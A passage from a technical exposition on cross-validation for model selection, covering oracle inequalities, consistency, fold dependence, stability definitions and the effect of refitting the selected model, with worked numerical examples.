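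A *margin condition* limits the share of patients whose probabilities are close to 50%, and its strongest form allows none. If every probability is below 40% or above 60%, each disagreement with $f^*$ adds at least 0.2 to the expected loss, so the variance condition holds with $b = 1/0.2 = 5$. A weaker version, due to Alexandre Tsybakov, requires only that the share of patients with probabilities within $t$ of 50% is at most a constant times $t^\alpha$. The error term in the oracle inequality below then falls like $v^{-(\alpha+1)/(\alpha+2)}$. If the probabilities spread smoothly across 50%, $\alpha$ is 1 and the rate is $v^{-2/3}$. Large values of $\alpha$ bring the rate close to $1/v$, and $\alpha = 0$, which imposes no condition, gives $1/\sqrt v$.

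### The oracle inequality

Mark van der Laan and Sandrine Dudoit gave a bound of this kind for cross-validation in 2003, and van der Vaart, Dudoit and van der Laan (2006), in *Oracle Inequalities for Multi-fold Cross Validation*, refined and extended it. Let $\mathcal{E}_j$ be the average excess risk of candidate $j$'s fold-trained models, and let $o$ be the candidate for which it is lowest. Under the variance condition, for any $\delta > 0$,

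$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{E}_w] \;\le\; (1+2\delta)\,\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{E}_o] + C_\delta\,\frac{1+\log M}{v},$$

where $C_\delta$ depends on $\delta$, $b$ and $L$ but not on $M$ or $v$.

The proof is shortest for a single hold-out set, where Blanchard and Massart (2006), in *Discussion of "2004 IMS Medallion Lecture"*, call it "disarmingly simple". The winner's score is no higher than the oracle's. So $\mathcal{E}_w - \mathcal{E}_o$ is at most the amount by which the difference between their scores falls below its mean. Apply Bernstein's inequality to every candidate's difference from the oracle, with $y = \log M + x$. By the union bound, all $M$ inequalities hold together with probability at least $1-e^{-x}$. The variance condition gives $\sigma \le \sqrt{b\mathcal{E}_w}+\sqrt{b\mathcal{E}_o}$ for the winner, so

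$$\mathcal{E}_w \;\le\; \mathcal{E}_o + \sqrt{\frac{2y}{v}}\left(\sqrt{b\,\mathcal{E}_w}+\sqrt{b\,\mathcal{E}_o}\right) + \frac{Ly}{3v}.$$

The square roots still contain $1/\sqrt v$. But for any $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1,

$$\sqrt{\frac{2by\,\mathcal{E}}{v}} \;\le\; \epsilon\,\mathcal{E} + \frac{by}{2\epsilon v},$$

because $2\sqrt{pq} \le p+q$ for positive numbers. This replaces each square root by a small fraction of the excess risk plus a term of order $1/v$. Moving $\epsilon\,\mathcal{E}_w$ to the left-hand side, setting $\epsilon = \delta/(1+\delta)$ and averaging over $x$ gives

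$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{E}_w] \;\le\; (1+2\delta)\,\mathcal{E}_o + (1+\delta)\left(\frac{b(1+\delta)}{\delta}+\frac L3\right)\frac{1+\log M}{v},$$

with the training data held fixed.

A small $\delta$ keeps the first term close to the oracle's excess risk but makes the second grow roughly in proportion to $1/\delta$. Suppose we are choosing among ten regression models with squared loss. Outcomes and predictions lie between 0 and 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, and all predictions are within 0.3 of $f^*$. Then $L = 1$ and $b = 0.25$. Suppose also that the oracle's excess risk is 0.0100, so its predictions typically differ from $f^*$ by 0.1.

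| $\delta$ | $(1+2\delta)\,\mathcal{E}_o$ | Second term, $v = 1{,}000$ | Bound, $v = 1{,}000$ | Second term, $v = 100{,}000$ | Bound, $v = 100{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0102 | 0.0853 | 0.0955 | 0.0009 | 0.0111 |
| 0.1 | 0.0120 | 0.0112 | 0.0232 | 0.0001 | 0.0121 |
| 0.5 | 0.0200 | 0.0054 | 0.0254 | 0.0001 | 0.0201 |

The analyst doesn't have to choose $\delta$, because the inequality holds for all values at once. A $\delta$ of 0.1 gives the lowest regret bound in the table with 1,000 held-out examples (0.013, compared with 0.077 from the slow bound), and 0.01 gives the lowest with 100,000 (0.001, compared with 0.008).

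In this example the oracle's excess risk stays the same as $v$ grows, so the best $\delta$ and the bound on regret both shrink like $1/\sqrt v$. Regret is guaranteed to fall like $\log M/v$ only if the oracle's excess risk falls that fast.

A better proof couldn't remove this limitation. Suppose one candidate always predicts 0.1 and the other always predicts −0.1, while the outcomes have a mean near zero and a standard deviation of 0.5. The difference between their squared losses is 0.4 times the outcome, so its standard deviation is 0.2 however close their risks are. The variance condition holds, but it compares each candidate with $f^*$, and neither is close to it. With 1,000 held-out examples the worst-case regret is 0.0011, and it falls like $1/\sqrt v$. Mitchell and van de Geer conjectured that selection by lowest score can't in general achieve a factor of exactly 1 in front of the oracle's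 excess risk, and suggested averaging the candidates as an alternative. In this example the average prediction is 0, which is nearly optimal. *An analysis of the cost of hyper-parameter selection via split-sample validation* (2019) also has a factor above 1 in its K-fold inequality for tuning penalised regression.

The number of candidates affects the fast bound more than the slow one, because $\log M$ appears without a square root. Going from 10 candidates to 1,000 multiplies $1+\log M$ by 2.4. Van der Vaart and colleagues point out that the bound is therefore pessimistic for very long lists, such as all subsets of $D$ variables, where $\log M$ grows in proportion to $D$. Their theorem does not account for similarity between candidates.

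Choosing the model with the lowest held-out score achieves the rate that the data allow, even if the analyst does not know $b$ or $\alpha$. Blanchard and Massart contrast this with methods that train on all the data and add a penalty for complexity. In classification, such penalties are hard to design without knowing the margin condition, and their theoretical constants are too pessimistic or depend on unknown features of the data. They call hold-out selection "our nemesis for theory", but add that it is unstable in practice, which is why people prefer cross-validation.

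### The oracle inequality for K folds

Van der Vaart and colleagues extend the argument to K folds by applying it to one fold at a time, as Cornec did for the slow bound, so the denominator is again the fold size $v$. With leave-one-out, $v$ is 1 and the bound is useless. Dudoit and van der Laan (2003), in *Asymptotics of Cross-Validated Risk Estimation in Estimator Selection and Performance Assessment*, likewise assume that the held-out sets grow without limit, which excludes leave-one-out. These limits come from the method of proof and don't show that leave-one-out selects badly.

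The K-fold theorem also has much larger constants. In the regression example with $\delta = 0.1$ and $v = 1{,}000$, its second term is 0.22 instead of 0.011, so the slow bound is better at that size. But the theorem covers some cases that Hoeffding's inequality doesn't, such as squared loss with Gaussian noise, if the predictions and $f^*$ are bounded.

Actual regret can be far below these bounds. Boileau, Hejazi and colleagues (2022), in *Cross-Validated Loss-Based Covariance Matrix Estimator Selection in High Dimensions*, used 5-fold cross-validation to choose among 74 ways of estimating a covariance matrix, the table of variances and covariances of a set of measurements. They proved an oracle inequality with the explicit constant

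$$C_\delta = 16L(1+\delta)^2\left(\frac13+\frac1\delta\right).$$

With 200 observations, $v$ is 40, and for $\delta = 0.5$ the second term is 11 times the largest possible loss. Yet in the simulations with 200 or more observations and at least half as many measurements as observations, the selected estimator was virtually equivalent to the oracle for six of the eight types of covariance matrix. The simulated data were Gaussian, so they didn't satisfy the theorem's assumption of bounded measurements.

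### Low regret without finding the best candidate

A selection rule can have low regret and still keep choosing the wrong candidate. A rule is *consistent* if its probability of choosing the best candidate approaches 1 as $n$ grows. *Linear Model Selection by Cross-validation* (Shao, 1993) showed that leave-one-out is not consistent for linear models.

Yang (2007), in *Consistency of Cross Validation for Comparing Regression Procedures*, gives an example simple enough to solve exactly. The outcomes are independent normal variables with mean zero and variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. The small model always predicts 0, which is correct. The large model predicts the average of its training outcomes, so it estimates a parameter that isn't needed. Let each split have $t$ training examples, and average the scores over all possible splits of that size. Yang's condition for the large model to win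 can be rearranged as

$$\frac{n\bar Y^2}{\hat\sigma^2} \;>\; 1+\frac nt ,$$

where $\bar Y$ and $\hat\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of all $n$ outcomes. The left-hand side is the square of the usual $t$ statistic for testing whether the mean is zero. Its distribution hardly changes once $n$ is moderately large, so the probability of a wrong choice depends on the split ratio and not on the amount of data.

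| Share of data used for training | Threshold $1+n/t$ | Chance that the large model wins |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all (leave-one-out) | 2.00 | 16% |
| 90% | 2.11 | 15% |
| 80% | 2.25 | 13% |
| 50% | 3.00 | 8% |
| 10% | 11.00 | 0.1% |

More data make the large model's estimate more accurate, so its disadvantage shrinks as fast as the noise in the comparison. *more limitations of cross validation and actionable recommendations* (2020) explains Shao's result the same way, noting that the difference in performance and its uncertainty have similar magnitudes. The only remedy within this scheme is to let the share of data used for training go to zero while the number of training examples still grows, whereas ordinary K-fold cross-validation usually trains on most of the data.

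The wrong choices add little prediction error. If the analyst uses the 80% split and refits the selected model on all $n$ outcomes, the expected regret in this example is about $0.52\,\sigma_\varepsilon^2/n$. With 100 observations, that is about half a percent of the noise variance, which no predictor can avoid. With 10,000 it is about 0.005%, even though the analyst still chooses the large model 13% of the time. Always using the large model would give an expected regret of $\sigma_\varepsilon^2/n$, only about twice as much.

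Lei gives general conditions under which K-fold cross-validation with a fixed number of folds finds the better of two regression procedures. The first, *risk dominance*, requires the worse procedure's excess risk to exceed the better one's by at least a fixed proportion, with high probability, at all large sample sizes. An excess risk 10% higher is enough, but the condition fails if the ratio of the two excess risks approaches 1. Neighbouring settings on a fine grid can have nearly equal excess risks, and choosing the worse one then adds little risk.

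Lei's second main condition is that $v$ times the worse procedure's excess risk grows without limit. The two-candidate formula explains why. Under risk dominance, the gap is of the same order as the worse procedure's excess risk $\mathcal{E}$, while $s_\Delta$ is at most of order $\sqrt{\mathcal{E}/v}$, so the ratio of the gap to $s_\Delta$ is at least of order $\sqrt{v\mathcal{E}}$. If both procedures fit a correct model with a fixed number of parameters, $\mathcal{E}$ falls like $1/n$ and $v\mathcal{E}$ stays bounded under K-fold splitting. But if the worse one is a flexible method whose excess risk falls like $1/\sqrt n$, then $v\mathcal{E}$ grows like $\sqrt n$ and the probability of a wrong choice goes to zero.

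Yang's simulations show the same contrast. He compared a straight line, a quadratic curve and a smoothing spline (a flexible curve) on samples of 100 to 1,600 points. When the true relationship was a straight line, more data did not improve the chance of choosing the line at any fixed split ratio, because the quadratic was correct too. When the true relationship was slightly curved, the chance of choosing the quadratic tended to rise with the sample size. When it had a sharp local dip that only the spline could follow, averaging over repeated splits selected the spline with little difficulty, even with 90% of the data used for training. Yang recommends splitting the data in half when at least one of the methods compared is flexible.

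Whether these errors matter depends on what the model is for. Lei notes that cross-validation often favours models that smooth too little, which can predict almost optimally but are harder to interpret. An irrelevant gene in the chosen model would mislead a researcher who wants to know which genes affect a disease, but it would barely matter to someone who only wants predictions.

A method that identifies the true model more reliably can make worse predictions. The Akaike and Bayesian information criteria, AIC and BIC, both add a penalty for each parameter to a measure of training error. In Yang's example, AIC chooses the large model when the squared $t$ statistic exceeds about 2, as leave-one-out does, while BIC requires it to exceed about $\log n$. BIC is therefore consistent. But suppose $n = 10{,}000$ and the true mean is 2.5 standard errors from zero. BIC then chooses the small model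 70% of the time, and its expected excess risk is about $4.9\,\sigma_\varepsilon^2/n$, compared with about $1.6\,\sigma_\varepsilon^2/n$ for cross-validation with the 80% split. *Evaluation and selection of models* (2008) cites a 2005 proof by Yang that no procedure can combine the strengths of the two criteria.

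## How the number of folds affects the comparison

The K-fold guarantees above depend on the fold size $v$, although each score averages the losses on all $n$ examples. With 200 examples and ten folds, $v$ is only 20. If a classifier errs 20% of the time, its measured error rate has a standard error of 8.9 percentage points on 20 independent test examples and 2.8 points on 200. The correlation between folds determines how close the standard error of a cross-validation score comes to 2.8 points.

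### Dependence between folds

Let $V$ be the variance of the average loss on one fold, and $C$ the covariance between the averages on two folds. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}(S) = \frac{V}{K} + \Big(1-\frac1K\Big)C .$$

If $C$ is zero, averaging over the folds divides the variance by $K$, as testing on $n$ independent examples would. If $C$ equals $V$, the average is as noisy as the error on a single fold. The folds' errors can covary because each fold also supplies training data for the models tested on the others. For example, if patients A and B are in different folds, each helps to train the model that predicts the other.

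Blum, Kalai and Langford (1999), in *Beating the Holdout*, showed that however strong this dependence is, the K-fold estimate is at least as accurate as one from a single hold-out set of $v$ examples. As in Cornec's argument, this follows from convexity, because the square of an average is at most the average of the squares. The guarantee covers a combination of the $K$ fold-trained models, for instance one that picks a fold-trained model at random for each prediction, but not the refitted winner. Abou-Moustafa and Szepesvári (2017), in *An a Priori Exponential Tail Bound for k-Folds Cross-Validation*, point out that the resulting bound on the squared error contains a term of order $K/n$, which makes it useless for leave-one-out.

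### When stability gives the precision of n examples

In 2011 Satyen Kale, Ravi Kumar and Sergei Vassilvitskii tried to show how much cross-validation gains over one hold-out set. As Abou-Moustafa and Szepesvári report it, their bound on the variance of the score is

$$\frac VK + \Big(1-\frac1K\Big)\beta\sqrt{\frac V2},$$

where $\beta$ measures how much the loss changes when a fresh example replaces one training example. The first term is the variance for independent folds, so a small $\beta$ would mean that dependence costs little. However, Nachum, Urbanke and Weinberger (2026), in *Minimax Limits of k-Fold Cross-Validation via Majority*, found an error in the proof. One step treats a fixed held-out fold as if it were an independent test point, so the bound does not follow from the argument given.

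Kumar and colleagues published a stronger result in 2013, using a weaker notion of stability. A short calculation shows why stability helps. For each held-out example $a$, let $h_a$ be its loss minus the risk of the model that predicted it. The average of the $h_a$ is $S - \bar R$, the error of the score as an estimate of the average risk of the fold-trained models. If $a$ and $b$ are different examples in the same fold, $h_a$ and $h_b$ have zero covariance, because their losses are independent once the model is fixed.

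Now take examples $a$ and $b$ from different folds. Let $h_a^*$ be the value of $h_a$ after a fresh example replaces $b$ in the training set, and define $h_b^*$ the same way with $a$ replaced. Once $h_a^*$ no longer depends on $b$, its product with $h_b$ averages to zero, because $h_b$ has mean zero over the choice of $b$. The same argument removes the other starred products, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}[h_a h_b] = \mathbb{E}\big[(h_a-h_a^*)(h_b-h_b^*)\big] \;\le\; \gamma, \qquad \gamma = \mathbb{E}\big[(h_a-h_a^*)^2\big].$$

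The quantity $\gamma$ is the *loss stability* of the 2013 paper. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the loss on one test example, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(S-\bar R) \;\le\; \frac{\sigma^2}{n} + \Big(1-\frac1K\Big)\gamma .$$

The score is therefore nearly as precise as an average over $n$ independent test examples whenever $n\gamma$ is much smaller than $\sigma^2$. For many regression methods $\gamma$ is of order $1/n^2$, so the second term is negligible. Under the same condition, the error $S-\bar R$ is approximately normal with variance $\sigma^2/n$, whether $K$ is 2 or $n$. This result is a central limit theorem from 2020, which *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation* (Bayle, Janson and Mackey, 2025) uses to study comparisons.

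The union bound needs large errors to be exponentially rare, so a small variance alone does not justify replacing $v$ with $n$ in it. Abou-Moustafa and Szepesvári prove an exponential bound for K-fold scores, but they need to bound the higher moments of the change in loss as well as its mean square.

### More folds can help or hurt

Nachum, Urbanke and Weinberger (2025), in *The Structure of Cross-Validation Error*, study the squared error of the score as an estimate of the refitted model's risk $R$. Their decomposition is

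$$\mathbb{E}\big[(S-R)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(\bar R-R)^2\big] + \Big(1-\frac1K\Big)C + \frac{\sigma^2}{n} + \text{correction}.$$

The first term comes from the difference between the fold-trained models and the refitted one. The second is the cost of dependence between folds, and the third is the error of $n$ independent test examples. The correction is small if the candidate's risk varies little from one training set to another. (One version of the formula in the paper has $\sigma^2/v$ in place of $\sigma^2/n$, but a later theorem and the accompanying text have it right.)

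In one of their examples, the first term dominates. Each input is a list of $d$ whole numbers modulo a prime $q$, and the answer is a fixed linear function of them. Any other linear function gives the right answer on only a fraction $1/q$ of the inputs. The learner picks at random among the linear functions that fit its training data, so it needs about $d$ examples to identify the right one. Suppose $d = 90$ and $n = 100$. With five folds, each model trains on 80 examples and is almost certainly wrong, while the model refitted on all 100 is almost certainly right. With 20 folds, each model trains on 95 examples and this difference nearly disappears.

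The majority rule is an example of the opposite kind. It ignores the inputs and always predicts the more common label in its training set, or 0 in a tie. If the labels are fair coin tosses, every model has a risk of exactly 50%, so $\bar R = R$ and the mean squared error is $1/(4n) + (1-1/K)\,C$.

Leave-one-out does badly here. Suppose the 200 labels split 100 to 100. Leaving out any example puts its label in the minority, so the model always predicts the wrong label and the estimated error is 100%. An even split has a probability of only 5.6%, but it alone adds 0.0141 to the mean squared error of the leave-one-out estimate, about eleven times the 0.00125 that independent test examples would give. The training error, usually the less trustworthy estimate, also has a mean squared error of exactly 0.00125 in this case.

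The same mechanism operates at every $K$. Example $b$ decides the prediction for $a$ only if the other labels in the training set used to predict $a$ are almost evenly split. If $a$ also decides the prediction for $b$, each example is predicted to have the other's label, so both predictions are right if the labels match and wrong if they differ. The covariance $C$ is a quarter of the probability that both examples are decisive. In leave-one-out, the two training sets share all their other examples, so both are decisive whenever those 198 labels split evenly, which has probability 5.7%. With two folds, the training sets share no examples and each must be almost evenly split, so the probability is 8.0% squared, or 0.6%.

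For any number of folds, Nachum and colleagues derive the exact value

$$C = 2^{-n}\sum_{j=0}^{v-1}\binom{v-1}{j}^2\binom{n-2v}{\lfloor (n-v)/2\rfloor - j},$$

which is of order $\sqrt K/n$ when the folds are large. For large even $n$, the mean squared error is smallest with two folds, at about

$$\frac{1}{4n}+\frac{1}{2\pi n} \approx \frac{0.41}{n}.$$

Three folds give the smallest covariance, but the factor $1-1/K$ is larger than with two folds, so the total error is larger too.

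### How far the stability bounds overstate the error

Removing a fold can change the majority only if the number of ones lies within about $\sqrt v$ of $n/2$. This has probability of order $\sqrt{v/n} = 1/\sqrt K$. For large samples, the chance that the prediction changes is $\arcsin(1/\sqrt K)/\pi$, which is 25% for two folds and 10% for ten. The rule is therefore least stable at $K=2$, which is also where cross-validation estimates its risk best.

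Older bounds are based on the probability that a prediction changes. When they are extended from leave-one-out to two folds, their limit on the squared error does not shrink as $n$ grows, so they are too large by a factor of order $n$. The bound with $\gamma$ is tighter because it is based on replacing only one example at a time, but at $K=2$ it is still too large by a factor of order $\sqrt n$. With two folds and 200 examples, $\gamma$ is 0.040 and the bound is 0.021, ten times the true error of 0.0020. With 20,000 examples, the bound is about a hundred times too large. For leave-one-out with 200 examples, it is less than twice the true error.

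The step $\mathbb{E}[h_ah_b] \le \gamma$ explains the difference because it allows for the worst case, in which the two models always change together. They nearly do in leave-one-out, but with two folds they change independently. Nachum and colleagues propose the majority rule as a minimum test for any future theory of cross-validation error.

### What the lower bounds cover

The majority rule also gives lower bounds for procedures that return the model with the lowest training error from some fixed class. If two models in the class disagree on some input, we can let the data source produce only that input, with a coin toss deciding which of the two answers is correct. Minimising the training error then means following the majority, apart from ties.

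The 2025 paper concludes that, under zero-one loss, for every such procedure and every $K$ there is a data source for which the mean squared error is at least a constant times $\sqrt K/n$. The bound does not apply to every source. It also does not rule out an error of order $1/n$ with five or ten folds, because $\sqrt K$ is then a constant. The 2025 paper states without qualification that these procedures cannot reach the rate $1/n$, whereas the 2026 paper limits this claim to numbers of folds that grow with $n$.

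A second bound, from 2026, does apply to small $K$. For large even $n$, every procedure in the family has a data source on which even the best number of folds gives a mean squared error about $1+2/\pi \approx 1.64$ times that of an estimate from $n$ independent test examples. On that source, cross-validation is no more accurate than a test set of about $0.61n$ independent examples.

The third bound, from 2025, is of order $K/n$, which is no better than a single fold up to a constant factor. It holds only for specially constructed procedures, a different one for each $K$. Each procedure counts the labels equal to 1 in its training set, divides by $\sqrt v$, rounds down, and predicts 0 if the result is even and 1 if it is odd. With coin-toss labels and large folds, $C$ is about $0.042/v$ however many other examples there are, so the score is never more precise than an average over about six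 independent folds.

All three results concern the accuracy of a single score. They give no lower bound on selection regret, which is zero on the coin-toss source because every model has the same risk there.

### The difference between two scores

Random error that shifts every candidate's score equally does not change which model wins. *Choice of V for V-Fold Cross-Validation in Least-Squares Density Estimation* (Arlot and Lerasle, 2018) therefore analyzes selection using the variance of the difference between two scores. If two scores each have standard deviation $s$ and their correlation is $\rho$, their difference has standard deviation $s\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$, which is smaller than $s$ only when $\rho$ exceeds one half.

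Suppose two fixed classifiers, each wrong on 20% of examples, are tested on the same 100 independent examples. Each measured error rate has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. If exactly one of them is right on 8% of examples, the difference between their measured error rates has a standard deviation of 2.8 points. If their errors are independent, the difference has a standard deviation of 5.7 points.

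In cross-validation, the difference between two candidates' losses also has its own dependence between folds. The calculation with $h_a$ applies equally well to this difference. But when the candidates are similar, the variance $\sigma_\Delta^2$ of the difference is small, so $\gamma_\Delta$ must be even smaller. Bayle and colleagues call a comparison *relatively stable* if $n\gamma_\Delta/\sigma_\Delta^2$ tends to zero.

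Two stable candidates can fail this condition. Bayle and colleagues prove this for the Lasso, a linear regression method that shrinks coefficients and sets some to zero, and for soft-thresholding, a simpler method that moves each least-squares coefficient towards zero by $\lambda/n$, stopping at zero. They compare two versions of each method, with penalties $\lambda$ and $\lambda+1$, where $\lambda$ grows like $\sqrt n$, and assume that at least one true coefficient is zero.

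The two versions differ by at most $1/n$ in each coefficient, so $\sigma_\Delta^2$ is of order $1/n^2$. The estimate of a coefficient that is truly zero varies on a scale of $1/\sqrt n$, and replacing one training example moves it by about $1/n$, so the replacement pushes it across the threshold with probability of order $1/\sqrt n$. A crossing changes the difference between the two versions by about $1/n$, or $1/n^2$ when squared, so $\gamma_\Delta$ is at least of order $1/n^{2.5}$. The ratio $n\gamma_\Delta/\sigma_\Delta^2$ therefore grows at least like $\sqrt n$ instead of shrinking.

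The simulations used ten coefficients, six of them zero, and ten folds, with 100 to 100,000 observations in total. Confidence intervals for a single Lasso's risk were accurate. Intervals for the difference in risk between two Lassos were much too narrow, and larger samples did not fix this. Comparisons of ridge regressions, which shrink coefficients without setting any to zero, were relatively stable. A safe alternative is to compute an interval for each candidate separately and combine the endpoints, but the result can be far too wide because it ignores the correlation between the candidates' scores.

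This failure matters more for significance tests than for selection. For soft-thresholding, $\gamma_\Delta$ is also at most of order $1/n^2$, so the noise in the score difference is at most of order $1/n$, compared with $1/\sqrt n$ for each score. The comparison is less precise than the usual formula implies but still much more precise than either score. Choosing the worse of two such similar candidates also adds little prediction error.

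Lei works out when relative stability holds for regressions that keep only the first $J$ terms of a series. Let $J^*$ be the number of terms with the lowest risk. Relative stability holds if both candidates use far fewer terms than $J^*$. It can also hold if one uses slightly more than $J^*$ and the other uses few enough. If both use at least $J^*$ terms, Lei's sufficient condition fails. Cross-validation can therefore reject, with some confidence, models that are too simple, but it has trouble separating models that overfit slightly.

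### Choosing K for precision

Arlot and Lerasle compute the variance of a score difference exactly for least-squares density estimation, where a typical task is to choose the bins of a histogram. If one corrects the scores for the smaller training sets, the variance is

$$A + \Big(1+\frac{4}{K-1}-\frac1n\Big)B ,$$

where $A$ and $B$ depend on the two histograms and on $n$ but not on $K$. The factor in front of $B$ falls from 5 at $K=2$ to 2 at $K=5$, and then only to about 1 for leave-one-out. Without the correction it is about 10 at $K=2$.

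The effect on selection was tested on 10,000 simulated data sets of 500 observations from each of two densities. When the scores were corrected for the bias from smaller training sets, using more folds led to better choices. For the first density, the chosen histogram's loss was on average 10.2 times the oracle's (the lowest loss of any candidate) with two folds, 7.5 times with five, 6.9 with ten and 6.4 with leave-one-out. For the second density, the ratio fell from 2.39 with two folds to 2.06 with leave-one-out. With ordinary, uncorrected cross-validation, the number of folds changed the ratio by less than 3%. Fewer folds mean smaller training sets, which make complicated histograms look worse. In these problems, that bias happened to offset the extra noise of using few folds.

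The table applies these results to 200 examples. The fold size is also the number of independent test examples that Blum and colleagues guarantee. For sufficiently stable candidates, that number is close to 200 in every row. The fifth column gives the number of independent test examples that would estimate the majority rule's risk as well as cross-validation does on coin-toss labels. The last column gives Arlot and Lerasle's variance factor for corrected scores, where lower is better.

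| Folds $K$ | Training size $n-v$ | Fold size $v$ | Fits per candidate | Equivalent test examples, majority rule | Variance factor, histogram comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 2 | 122 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 160 | 40 | 5 | 102 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 180 | 20 | 10 | 83 | 1.4 |
| 200 | 199 | 1 | 200 | 16 | 1.0 |

The best values in the last two columns are at opposite ends of the table, so no single $K$ is the most precise for every problem. Five or ten folds avoid the worst value in both columns, and ten folds need only a twentieth as many model fits as leave-one-out.

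## From fold-trained models to the refitted winner

The number of folds also determines how much more data the refitted winner is trained on than the fold-trained models were. If one candidate improves more than another with the extra $v$ examples, their ranking can change.

### Learning curves that cross

Suppose a flexible candidate has expected risk $\mu_1(t) = 0.10 + 8/t$ after training on $t$ examples, and a simple one has $\mu_2(t) = 0.18 + 1/t$. The simple one is better up to 87 examples and the flexible one from 88 onwards. With $n = 100$:

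| Training examples | Where this size occurs | Flexible candidate | Simple candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | two folds | 0.260 | **0.200** |
| 80 | five folds | 0.200 | **0.193** |
| 90 | ten folds | **0.189** | 0.191 |
| 100 | refit | **0.180** | 0.190 |

Even if the scores had no noise, cross-validation with two or five folds would select the simple candidate, giving a regret of one percentage point. With ten folds, the right candidate scores better, but by only 0.2 points, a difference that the noise in 100 held-out losses would easily hide.

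For these two curves, the problem goes away with more data: two-fold cross-validation ranks the candidates correctly from $n = 176$, and five-fold from $n = 110$. But this relies on the curves staying fixed as $n$ grows, and in high-dimensional problems they often move. For example, least squares with $p$ independent Gaussian features and noise variance 1 has an expected excess risk of $p/(t-p-1)$ when trained on $t$ examples. With $n = 1{,}000$ and $p = 500$, this is 1.25 for the models trained in ten-fold cross-validation and 1.00 after the refit. If the other candidate always predicts zero and has an excess risk of 1.1, ten-fold cross-validation favours it even though least squares is better after the refit. With 100,000 examples and 50,000 features, these risks are almost the same but the cross-validation scores are far less noisy, so cross-validation is nearly certain to choose the wrong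 candidate.

Jain, Braun and Imaizumi (2026), in *High-Dimensional Off-Policy Evaluation without Sample Splitting using an Onsager Correction*, study this regime for models that predict the rewards of decisions from logged data. Their candidates are versions of a neural network after different numbers of training steps. They point out that refitting on all the data can change the candidates' ranking, so selection on held-out data can be suboptimal. They instead estimate the risk of the network trained on all the data from that same data, correcting for each example's influence on its own prediction. The proof requires Gaussian inputs and a fixed, finite set of stopping times.

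Learning curves also cross in practice. *LCDB 1.1* (2025), a database of learning curves, reports that crossings make selection harder for successive halving. This method trains all candidates on a small sample, drops the worse ones and trains the rest on more data.

### Adding the effect of the refit to a guarantee

Suppose we know that the winner's expected risk at training size $n-v$ is within $r$ of the lowest on the list. Suppose also that going from $n-v$ to $n$ examples changes each candidate's expected risk by at most $\varepsilon$. Let $o$ be the candidate with the lowest expected risk at size $n$. Then

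$$\mu_w(n) \;\le\; \mu_w(n-v)+\varepsilon \;\le\; \mu_o(n-v)+r+\varepsilon \;\le\; \mu_o(n)+r+2\varepsilon .$$

The refit therefore adds at most $2\varepsilon$ to the regret. This is often pessimistic, because only differences between candidates matter. Write $g_j = \mu_j(n-v)-\mu_j(n)$ for what candidate $j$ gains from the refit. Then

$$\mu_w(n)-\mu_o(n) = \big[\mu_w(n-v)-\mu_o(n-v)\big] + g_o - g_w .$$

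If every candidate gains five points from refitting, all the scores are five points too pessimistic, but their order and the regret don't change. With five folds in the first example, the flexible candidate gains 2 points and the simple one 0.25, and this difference of 1.75 points turns the simple candidate's lead of 0.75 points into a deficit of 1. If more data never makes any candidate worse, all the gains lie between 0 and $\varepsilon$, and the refit adds at most $\varepsilon$ to the regret.

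### A candidate that tosses a coin

This argument requires a bound $r$ on *expected* risks. The Hoeffding bound for K folds concerns $\bar R_j$, the average risk of the particular fold-trained models that the candidate produced, and this average can differ greatly from the expected risk.

Suppose candidate A is a fixed rule that errs on 45% of examples. Each time candidate B is trained, an independent fair coin toss decides whether it returns the correct rule or its exact opposite, so its risk is either 0 or 1. B's expected risk is 0.5 at every sample size, so $\varepsilon = 0$, and A is the better choice by 5 points.

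With five folds and a large $n$, A scores close to 0.45. B scores 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, depending on how many of its five models are the wrong way round. B wins if at most two of them are, which has probability $(1+5+10)/32 = 1/2$. The refit then tosses the coin again, so the model that goes into use has an expected risk of 0.5. The expected regret is $\tfrac12 \times 0.05 = 0.025$, and it stays there however large $n$ becomes. (This compares expected risks. Against the better of the two refitted models the expected regret is 0.25, because B's refit is perfect half the time and cross-validation can't foresee when.)

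More folds help here because each one adds a toss. With ten folds, B wins 38% of the time, and with very many folds its score settles near 0.5. Adding examples to each fold only makes the measurement of the same five tosses more precise.

Hoeffding's inequality remains correct in this example. Once training is over, it bounds the distance between B's score and the average risk of B's five models, and here that distance is zero. When B wins, its fold-trained models are better than A on average, but they aren't used unless the analyst keeps them instead of refitting. The coin-toss case is therefore a counterexample to the selection bound of Jiang and colleagues, which is stated for expected risks. By contrast, *Data-driven Smooth-to-hard Spectral Regularization for General Linear Inverse Problems* (2026) limits its oracle inequality to models trained on part of the data and notes that extending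 the guarantee to a refitted model would require a further stability argument.

Less artificial candidates, such as the linear-function learner of Nachum and colleagues, can behave like B at certain sample sizes. If the inputs are lists of $d$ zeros and ones and the learner trains on exactly $d$ examples, it finds the right function about 61% of the time when $d$ is large. Otherwise it errs on half of all inputs. With ten more examples, its chance of missing the right function is below 0.1%.

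### Definitions of stability

B lacks stability. Stability has several definitions, which differ in the type of change to the training set they cover and in how they measure its effect on the loss for a new example.

- *Leave-one-out stability* is the typical size of the change in loss when one training example is removed.
- *Perturb-one stability* is the typical size of the change when a fresh example replaces one training example.
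- *Uniform stability* is a limit $\beta_t$ on the change when one of $t$ training examples is removed, and it must hold for practically every training set and every new example.

In the first two, "typical size" can be the mean absolute change, the root mean square, or the largest possible change. The quantity $\gamma$ from the discussion of fold correlations is a mean-square version of perturb-one stability, applied to the loss minus the model's risk.

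Replacing an example amounts to removing it and adding another, so the perturb-one change is at most twice the leave-one-out change. But a small perturb-one change doesn't guarantee a small leave-one-out change. Lei gives the example of a procedure that returns the average of its data and adds 1 if the number of observations is odd. Replacing one observation barely changes the result, but removing one shifts it by about 1. Perturb-one stability can thus limit the effect of which examples happen to be in the training set, but not the effect of the training set's size, which the refit also changes.

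The one-nearest-neighbour classifier is stable on average but not uniformly stable. Removing one of $t$ training examples can change the predictions only for new examples that were closest to it, which are on average a fraction $1/t$ of all new examples. The mean change in loss is therefore at most $L/t$. But the loss on an affected example can change by the full $L$, so $\beta_t = L$ at every sample size.

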